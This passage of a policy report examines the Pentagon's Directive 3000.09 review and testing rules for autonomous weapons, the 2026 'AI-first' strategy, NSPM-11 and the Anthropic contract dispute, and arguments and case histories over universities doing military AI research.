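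Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revised directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal, accountability and security risks of autonomous weapons. The directive's weakest point is probably its flexible wording. Because it sets no minimum level of human judgment, two commanders could both follow it and still leave very different amounts to the machine.

The testing rules are more concrete, and they cover semi-autonomous weapons too. The services must test each weapon in realistic conditions, against an adversary who adapts and takes countermeasures. The weapon must complete its engagements within the time and area the commander intended, or break off or ask the operator for more input. Testers must also look for unanticipated emergent behavior. If the software changes after the initial operational tests, the service must check that the change has not degraded critical safety features.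 The directive requires the services to reduce the risk of unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still carrying out the mission. It does not demand the lowest possible risk, since a weapon could achieve that only by never engaging a target.

Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve at both stages. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering before development and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment before fielding.

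In the first review, the officials check whether the design leaves room for human judgment, how the targeting logic accounts for people and objects that are not targets, and how the service plans to test the weapon. They also need a preliminary legal review. By the second review, the service must have demonstrated all this in tests, trained its operators and completed a full legal review. It must also be able to monitor the weapon in use and reprogram it quickly if it behaves in unintended ways. If the algorithms, missions, environment or targets later change enough to fall outside the approval, the weapon must go through both reviews again.

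Four kinds of weapon can skip the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people aboard, against sudden or massed attacks
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as electronic jamming

Except for semi-autonomous weapons, the exemption covers only attacks on equipment, not people. The services still have to test exempt weapons and review their legality.

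The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review for urgent military need. The waiver clause does not mention the separate testing rules, so those seem to remain in force. By law, the Pentagon must notify Congress of any waiver, report changes to the directive to the defense committees within 30 days, and send them a yearly report through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service, senior officials have not publicly confirmed whether the United States has developed such weapons.

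### A hypothetical vehicle, from driving to choosing targets

In a hypothetical case, the Army pays a university to help develop a robot vehicle that drives itself over rough ground, like those that researchers test at the RELLIS campus. At first the vehicle carries no weapon. Directive 3000.09 does not apply, because it excludes unarmed platforms, however autonomous. The AI ethical principles do apply, so the Army should make sure that the vehicle has defined uses, proper documentation and a way to shut it down.

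The Army then mounts a machine gun, which a soldier aims and fires by radio. The directive now applies, and the vehicle is a semi-autonomous weapon, the category in which Human Rights Watch puts remotely operated armed drones. The Army has to test it, train the operators and review its legality. It does not need the senior review, but it should document why before formal development and again before fielding. If engineers add software that spots people and vehicles and ranks them on the soldier's screen, the vehicle stays in the same category as long as the soldier decides which targets to engage. In practice, this could differ little from letting the software choose, since a soldier with two seconds to approve the top suggestion is not adding much judgment.

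Finally, a software update lets the vehicle choose targets and fire on its own. It is now an autonomous weapon and needs both senior approvals, even if it keeps the old remote-control mode, because the directive requires review of any weapon that has an autonomous mode. A stop button makes the vehicle operator-supervised, but that alone does not exempt it. It would be exempt if it only shot down drones that were attacking a group of deployed robot vehicles, with a soldier supervising. It would need the full review to fire at enemy troops, even with the same gun and much the same software.

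None of these rules binds the university directly. The directive applies only to parts of the Defense Department, so the university would take on such duties only through its contract. The Army would have good reason to include some of them in the contract, since it will later need test records and evidence of how the software works.

University research also tends to come before the senior reviews, the directive's best-known safeguard. Outside the largest programs, formal development begins only after a preliminary design review, at the end of the phase in which engineers mature the technology. "Fielding" means operational use and excludes tests, exercises and experiments. A university could therefore help build and test a prototype that picks its own targets before the three officials had reviewed it, though the Army would still have to follow the directive's rules on design and testing.

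### The January strategy and the dispute with Anthropic

Hegseth issued the AI strategy on January 9, 2026, to make the military an "AI-first" force. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a law firm's summary for contractors, describes three measures that could affect the existing rules.

The strategy's most disputed requirement is for "any lawful use" terms. It gave the Pentagon 180 days, until early July, to put them into every contract for AI services. Many AI companies forbid certain uses of their models, but under the new terms a supplier could not forbid the military any lawful use. Directive 3000.09 still binds the department whatever a supplier allows, but the terms remove an outside check, and the Pentagon can rewrite its own directive. The terms may never apply to a project like the one in Texas, because a contract for vehicle research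 is probably not a purchase of AI services.

The strategy also created a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive requirements that do not come from statute. Its targets include obstacles in testing and certification. Department policy, not statute, requires the senior review of autonomous weapons, so the board could perhaps waive it, although the directive gives that power to the deputy secretary. It is unclear which rule would prevail.

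The last measure concerns new commercial models, which the Pentagon wants to be able to deploy within 30 days of their public release. That schedule works for office software, but in a weapon, the service would have to test each new model as a software change. A month seems short for that unless the service can automate most of the tests, which the directive encourages.

The Pentagon was already in a dispute over such limits with Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. The dispute concerned the agreed terms of an AI contract, and in January and February the Pentagon responded with threats and punitive measures. According to Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed*, a federal district court declared these unlawful in late March and blocked them with a preliminary injunction. The Congressional Research Service has a separate paper on the dispute because it involved autonomous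 weapons. The injunction is temporary and concerns the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic, so it leaves open whether a company that sells AI to the military should have a say in how the military uses it.

### NSPM-11 and the overdue update

President Donald Trump sided with the Pentagon on that question in June. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires agencies to ensure that no supplier can block, disable or degrade an AI system on which troops depend, or materially change it without the government's approval. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, where the law permits, though they can grant exceptions of up to a year. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* notes that this is widely seen as a response to the Anthropic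 case, though the memorandum does not name the company. The termination rule refers only to "companies", so it does not obviously cover universities.

NSPM-11 gave the defense secretary 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required annual reviews of the directive after that. The update must respect the chain of command and fit the memorandum's general policies. But the White House did not say which definitions, tests or approvals should change, so the order could lead to minor edits or to a much weaker review of autonomous weapons.

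The rest of the memorandum tells agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment, but it also requires AI to be rigorously tested, reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. Two of these qualities closely match the "reliable" and "governable" principles of 2020. The memorandum also ordered standard test methods for national security AI within 120 days. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the privacy advocacy group EPIC, says the memorandum only "pays lip service" to constitutional rights and civil liberties.

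The 90 days ended on September 3, 2026. By early December there was no public report that the Pentagon had issued the update, so it appears to be about three months late. The Pentagon may have issued it without announcing it, since the law requires it to notify only Congress of changes. The January 2023 text remains the latest public version. It applies to combatant commands, so if it is still in force, it would also govern the Autonomous Warfare Command that Hegseth plans to create.

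Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, published in July while the update was pending, recommended a modest revision. It argued that officials and commentators often use "semi-autonomous", "operator-supervised" and "lethal autonomous" interchangeably, which can lead to dangerous oversights once a weapon is in use. It also questioned whether the current categories are detailed enough for different kinds of target groups and for new platforms that use AI in new ways. That concern seems reasonable, because the hypothetical vehicle with a ranked list of targets stays in the same category even as the soldier's role shrinks.

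### Faster fielding or the existing reviews

Hegseth argues for speed because he sees military AI as a race. In a January speech he complained that the Pentagon's committees take months or years, and said the risks of "moving too slowly outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". A practical argument for autonomy itself is that enemies can jam radio links, and a weapon that needs an operator's approval may be useless when the link fails. The US government also argued in a March 2018 white paper that automated targeting can make strikes more accurate and reduce the risk to civilians. If that is right, delaying its use also leaves civilians at greater risk.

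Supporters of the reviews reply that testing is part of making a weapon work. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Oliverio that responsible AI "should be considered the same as operationally effective AI". The Pentagon argued similarly in its 2022 plan that soldiers who trust a system will adopt it sooner. In GAO's survey, six of the ten officials said their teams had identified risks in using their projects in operations. Reviews are meant to find such risks, but finding one does not mean that a project is unsafe.

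The evidence for moving quickly is stronger for AI in general than for autonomous weapons. Most of the Pentagon's 378 uses of AI don't need the senior review, so dropping it would do little to speed them up. The review applies to a small class of weapons whose errors could kill people nobody meant to attack, and the deputy secretary can already waive it in emergencies. The humanitarian argument for autonomous weapons also depends on testing, because without it nobody can know whether they are more accurate than soldiers.

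The Pentagon's structure now favors speed. In August 2025 it moved the chief digital and artificial intelligence officer (CDAO), who oversees Responsible AI, under the under secretary for research and engineering. The January memos made that under secretary the department's only chief technology officer, supported by a group that clears bureaucratic obstacles. The same official is also one of the three who must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development under the 2023 directive.

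## Arguments over universities doing military AI research

Since the Pentagon's rules on AI do not bind universities, each university must decide for itself which military work to accept. Opponents object to secrecy, limits on publication, the exclusion of foreign staff and reliance on one powerful funder. They also argue that a university shares responsibility for the weapons its research makes possible. Careful contract terms can address some of these objections, but responsibility for weapons is harder to address this way because a university rarely controls how the military later uses its research.

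### What advocates claim

The Association of American Universities (AAU), which represents leading research universities, argues that UARCs meet long-term needs that government and companies cannot meet as effectively. It credits federally funded university research with helping to develop GPS, lithium batteries and night-vision goggles. These examples show that soldiers ended up using university research, but not that a company would have done worse. AAU also has an interest in the argument, since by its own count leading research universities do 67 percent of Pentagon-funded academic research.

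Advocates also value universities as independent advisers. University researchers can test a drone without a commercial stake in the result, and the conflict-of-interest rules for UARCs exist partly to protect that independence. But a laboratory that is independent of companies still has a reason to please the Army if it hopes for another contract.

There is better evidence that universities provide test sites and trained graduates. The Army and several companies have used the range at RELLIS, and Carnegie Mellon's courses supplied staff to the Army AI Integration Center. It is harder to say how much this has improved the Army's equipment.

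*CMU, U.S. Army Partner To Create AI For Future Wars* (Boden, 2019) reports that when the Army activated its AI task force in Pittsburgh in February 2019, military representatives said that adversaries were already developing AI and that the Army needed universities' help to minimize American casualties. This argument is plausible for some uses, since a self-driving supply truck puts no driver at risk. The claim that AI will reduce casualties over a whole war is a prediction, and opponents predict the opposite because they expect autonomous weapons to let armies fight faster and on a larger scale.

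### Who decides what researchers may publish

Whether a project is open depends mainly on which of three categories it falls into:

- **Fundamental research** is basic or applied work whose results scientists would ordinarily publish. Foreign students can generally take part, and the university can share the results. To keep this status, it has to refuse terms that let the sponsor block publication.
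- **Controlled research** is unclassified but restricted, often because export rules cover the technology. The sponsor may review papers before publication, and foreign staff may need a government license to see the data.
- **Classified research** requires security clearances, which the government normally gives only to US citizens, and secure rooms. The results go only to people with clearance and a need to see them.

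Carnegie Mellon University described its cooperative agreement with the Army as fundamental research, though the aim was "robust operational solutions" for handling intelligence and supporting decisions. "Fundamental" refers to whether results can be shared openly, so neither that term nor the type of award shows how close the research is to military use.

A UARC contract can cover all three kinds of work because the sponsor assigns work one task order at a time. The University of Hawaii's draft contract with the Navy shows what restrictions a university might accept. McClain (2006), then the university's interim president, told its regents in *Recommendation concerning the University Affiliated Research Center* that the Navy would have the final say over which "sensitive and inappropriate" information researchers could not disclose, even in unclassified work. McClain replied to critics that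 researchers would accept these limits voluntarily and that some of the university's other contracts already limited publication.

The draft also let the Navy impose task orders that the university did not want. According to McClain, the university's lawyers looked at more than 3,000 orders, worth some $3 billion, that the Navy had given its other UARCs since 1997, and found no case of the Navy doing so. The practical risk was therefore small, but the university would still have given up its right to refuse an order.

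An opponent writing in Hawaii Reporter objected that security clearances would give the university less control over the choice of researchers, and that people who had seen protected information could not share it for at least three years after finishing their work. McClain's lawyers advised that the conflict-of-interest rules would affect only people on UARC projects. This is a fair reply for the rest of the faculty, but it doesn't help a foreign doctoral student whose adviser moves into restricted work.

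Texas A&M's partnership with the Army began with a cooperative agreement, under which the university's researchers published the RELLIS-3D driving data. It is unclear whether the switch to a contract in 2021 changed what they may publish.

### The Navy's center in Hawaii

The Navy recommended a UARC at the University of Hawaii in July 2004, and the dispute lasted about four years. Students, faculty and Native Hawaiian groups occupied McClain's office from April 28 to May 4, 2005. That November, the faculty senate at Manoa, the main campus, voted 31 to 18 to ask the administration to reject the center (Gima, 2008, *UH to sign off on Navy center*). The campus's interim chancellor, Denise Konan, publicly opposed it in December.

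However, McClain reported that the overwhelming majority of Manoa's 100 most productive researchers supported the center, and that a poll by an association of research investigators found a similar preference. Both results come from one campus and concern a Navy center that was not specifically about AI, so they are a poor guide to what AI researchers think today. They suggest, though, that a faculty vote and a poll of active researchers can produce opposite results.

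McClain sided with individual scholars' freedom to pursue unpopular research. As a compromise, he proposed attaching the center to the statewide university system instead of the Manoa campus. The center would do no classified work for the first three years and would be reviewed in the third. The regents approved the contract 7 to 1, with one abstention, on September 27, 2007, and the university signed it in mid-2008.

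Neither side's predictions held up well. Opponents had feared secret weapons research, and McClain had cited an estimate that 15 percent of the work would be classified. The university later said that it did no classified research under the five-year contract. But it did not always make the unclassified work public. Gima quoted the university's vice president for research, Jim Gaines, promising to publicize all the task orders. Five years later Beverly Deepe Keever, a retired professor there and an opponent of the center, wrote in Civil Beat (2013) that the university had announced three contracts and then released no more documents. The university referred Keever to the Navy, which had not produced the records about five months after a formal request.

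Supporters had overestimated the center's funding. They had spoken of up to $10 million a year, or $50 million over five years, but Keever found only $6.75 million in the university's annual reports. The center's first contract later grew to $59 million over nearly 11 years, including an extension and extra funding, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser. In December 2024 the University of Hawaiʻi (2024) announced a new five-year contract worth $110 million and said the center's funding since 2008 totaled more than $175 million.

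### KAIST, Carnegie Mellon and responsibility for weapons

In 2018, 56 AI and robotics researchers from several countries announced a boycott of KAIST, a leading South Korean university, over autonomous weapons. KAIST had opened a center for AI and defense with the arms company Hanwha Systems, and a Korean newspaper reported that the center would join "the global competition to develop autonomous arms". In a letter organized by Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales, the researchers promised not to visit KAIST, host its staff or join its research until its president assured them that the center would not develop autonomous weapons "lacking meaningful human control". The signers included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell (Conn, 2018, *AI and Robotics Researchers Boycott South Korea Tech Institute*).

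KAIST's president, Sung-Chul Shin, gave that assurance within days, and the signatories ended the boycott on April 9. But Shin said that KAIST had never intended to build such weapons, so the pledge may not have changed any project. The signatories were also self-selected, so their number is weak evidence of how common their view is among AI researchers.

A university can keep a pledge not to build autonomous weapons and still supply a large part of one, because software that steers a supply truck can also steer a vehicle whose gun picks its own targets. Shin described the center's subjects as logistics, aviation training and unmanned navigation, according to Times Higher Education's *Korean university warned of boycott over ‘killer robot’ fears*. Unmanned navigation is also central to the Army's autonomy work in Texas.

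A university could try to write limits on later uses of its research into its contract. The Pentagon would probably resist, given its dispute with Anthropic over similar limits. A US university that copied KAIST's pledge on "meaningful human control" would also seem to hold itself to a stricter standard than its sponsor's, because Directive 3000.09 requires only "appropriate levels of human judgment".

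Objections did not stop Carnegie Mellon's work with the Army's AI task force. In February 2019, members of the student group SDS wrote in the campus newspaper that the university's president, Farnam Jahanian, had committed the university to the task force without asking students, faculty or staff (Pittsburgh Post-Gazette, 2019). Jahanian saw discussion of the ethics of military AI as one of the "important benefits" of hosting the task force, according to Task & Purpose. He may be right, but discussion is a benefit only if it can change a project, and in that remark he did not name one that it had changed.

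Protests returned during the war in Gaza, when dozens of activists rallied against what they called "the CMU-to-war-machine pipeline". University spokesman Peter Kerwin told PublicSource that Carnegie Mellon does not conduct weapons research and that faculty choose whether to seek military money. His first claim depends on what counts as weapons research, because the task force's early software for recognizing military vehicles, though not itself a weapon, would be useful in one.

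None of these disputes involved Texas A&M, so they do not show what its students and faculty think of the Army's work. But the question of responsibility also applies to the university's vehicle research. The best reply to the objection is that the same software can keep soldiers out of danger and that rivals will develop it anyway. That is a reason to do the research, but the university still shares responsibility for a foreseeable use.

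### The Pentagon's pressure over foreign ties

Most campus protesters want less military involvement, but in 2026 the Pentagon also pressed universities to be less open to certain foreign partners. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party had reviewed Pentagon-funded research published between June 2023 and June 2025. It found about 1,400 papers with Chinese partners, more than 700 of them with institutions tied to China's defense sector. It is unclear from these counts how many of the papers gave the Chinese military anything it could not have read in a journal.

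In January 2026 Emil Michael, under secretary for research and engineering at the Department of War (the Pentagon's newer name), ordered more spot checks of research awards, a shared database of risk reviews and, where practical, automated vetting. The order also barred companies on a US list of Chinese military companies from receiving assistance awards for fundamental research, according to the department's *The War Department Strengthens Measures to Protect DOW‑Funded Research*.

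New rules in March turned this into work for individual researchers. Reviewers now check proposals against 13 government lists of foreign entities, up from four, according to Northwestern University's *Department of Defense Issues Updated Risk Matrix for Fundamental Research*. A project cannot be funded if a researcher on it is actively doing research with a listed institution or if it uses that institution's equipment. If a researcher has published in the past five years with someone now at a listed institution, the project can go ahead only with measures to reduce the risk.

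The Pentagon updated its own list of foreign institutions in July, and it now has 130 entries, most of them Chinese, with several in Iran and Russia. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2025 Lists Published in Response to Section 1286* includes military academies, but also large general universities such as Fudan, Shanghai Jiao Tong and Moscow State, where many scientists could easily have a former co-author. From fiscal 2026, the law bars the Pentagon from funding fundamental research done with any listed institution. The ban covers grants, contracts and other assistance, so it restricts a university equally under a UARC contract or a cooperative agreement. Fundamental research can still be published.

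On August 17 the Pentagon ordered 30 universities to review their foreign ties and report by August 31, or risk their eligibility for future federal research funding. The full list in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon probes 30 U.S. academic institutions for potential ties to adversaries* omits Texas A&M but includes five universities with University Affiliated Research Centers (UARCs): MIT, Johns Hopkins, Penn State, Southern California and UT Austin. The Pentagon did not explain its choices, so being on or off the list does not prove whether a university's foreign ties are improper.

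Sarah Spreitzer of the American Council on Education, which represents university presidents, objected that the announcement suggested wrongdoing without evidence, according to *Pentagon pushes ‘zero tolerance’ audit on foreign university partnerships* (Hollingsworth, 2026). Spreitzer also worried that the Pentagon would hold universities liable for partnerships formed before the list existed. The council helped create the first version, and Spreitzer said most of the council's members had since moved away from research partnerships with the institutions on the list.

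The universities complied anyway, and on October 19 the Pentagon announced that all 30 had dealt with the ties it had identified, taking more than 80 actions to end relationships. Some of these actions were precautionary and involved institutions not on the list, according to *Pentagon Says All 30 Audited Universities Cut Ties With Foreign Entities* (2026). The Pentagon praised seven universities, including UT Austin, for doing more than the minimum.

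This episode is the best evidence for the objection about dependence. Within about two months of a threat to their funding, universities also gave up relationships that no list prohibited. Some of the ties may well have been unwise, and the Pentagon has a legitimate interest in keeping its research away from foreign militaries. Spreading grants across several agencies would not have protected the universities, because the threat covered federal research money in general. The Cipher Brief's *The National Security Rationale for U.S.-Funded Academic Research*, an opinion article, describes the Trump administration suspending or canceling grants to punish universities over antisemitism and diversity policies, which are unrelated to the research. State money gives Texas A&M some protection, though a state legislature can make demands too.

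### Arizona State and the value of a designation

A university can get a lot of military research without a UARC. Arizona State University has none, but in February 2026 it expected to spend nearly $100 million of Pentagon research money that fiscal year. Its defense research spending had tripled since 2018. The university's announcement, which appears in Small Wars Journal's *A new chapter in national security research at ASU* (2026), claims that this spending puts it above some universities with UARCs.

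The claim is plausible. In fiscal 2024, only four of the 15 centers received more than $100 million in federal obligations. But Arizona State's figure covers a whole university, while each UARC figure covers a single center, whose host may have other Pentagon projects. A fair comparison would use whole universities in the same year, and Arizona State would probably rank lower.

Even so, Arizona State and Hawaii are fairly strong evidence that the UARC designation does not determine how much money a university receives. Hawaii had a UARC and earned little from it for five years. Arizona State built its business by competing for funding. Since 2015 it has had a program that helps faculty write proposals to DARPA, and it reports more of DARPA's awards for young faculty than any other university.

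A UARC designation mainly affects the terms of the work. It lets a center receive contracts without competing for them and usually brings better pay. McClain estimated that Hawaii would collect about 25 percent more than under ordinary research contracts, because the Navy would cover more of the university's costs and pay a fee. Without a UARC, Texas A&M has to bid more often and probably earns thinner margins, but the amount of military AI research it can do is not capped. It also avoids the limits on bidding against companies, which matter more to a university that wants many customers for its test range.
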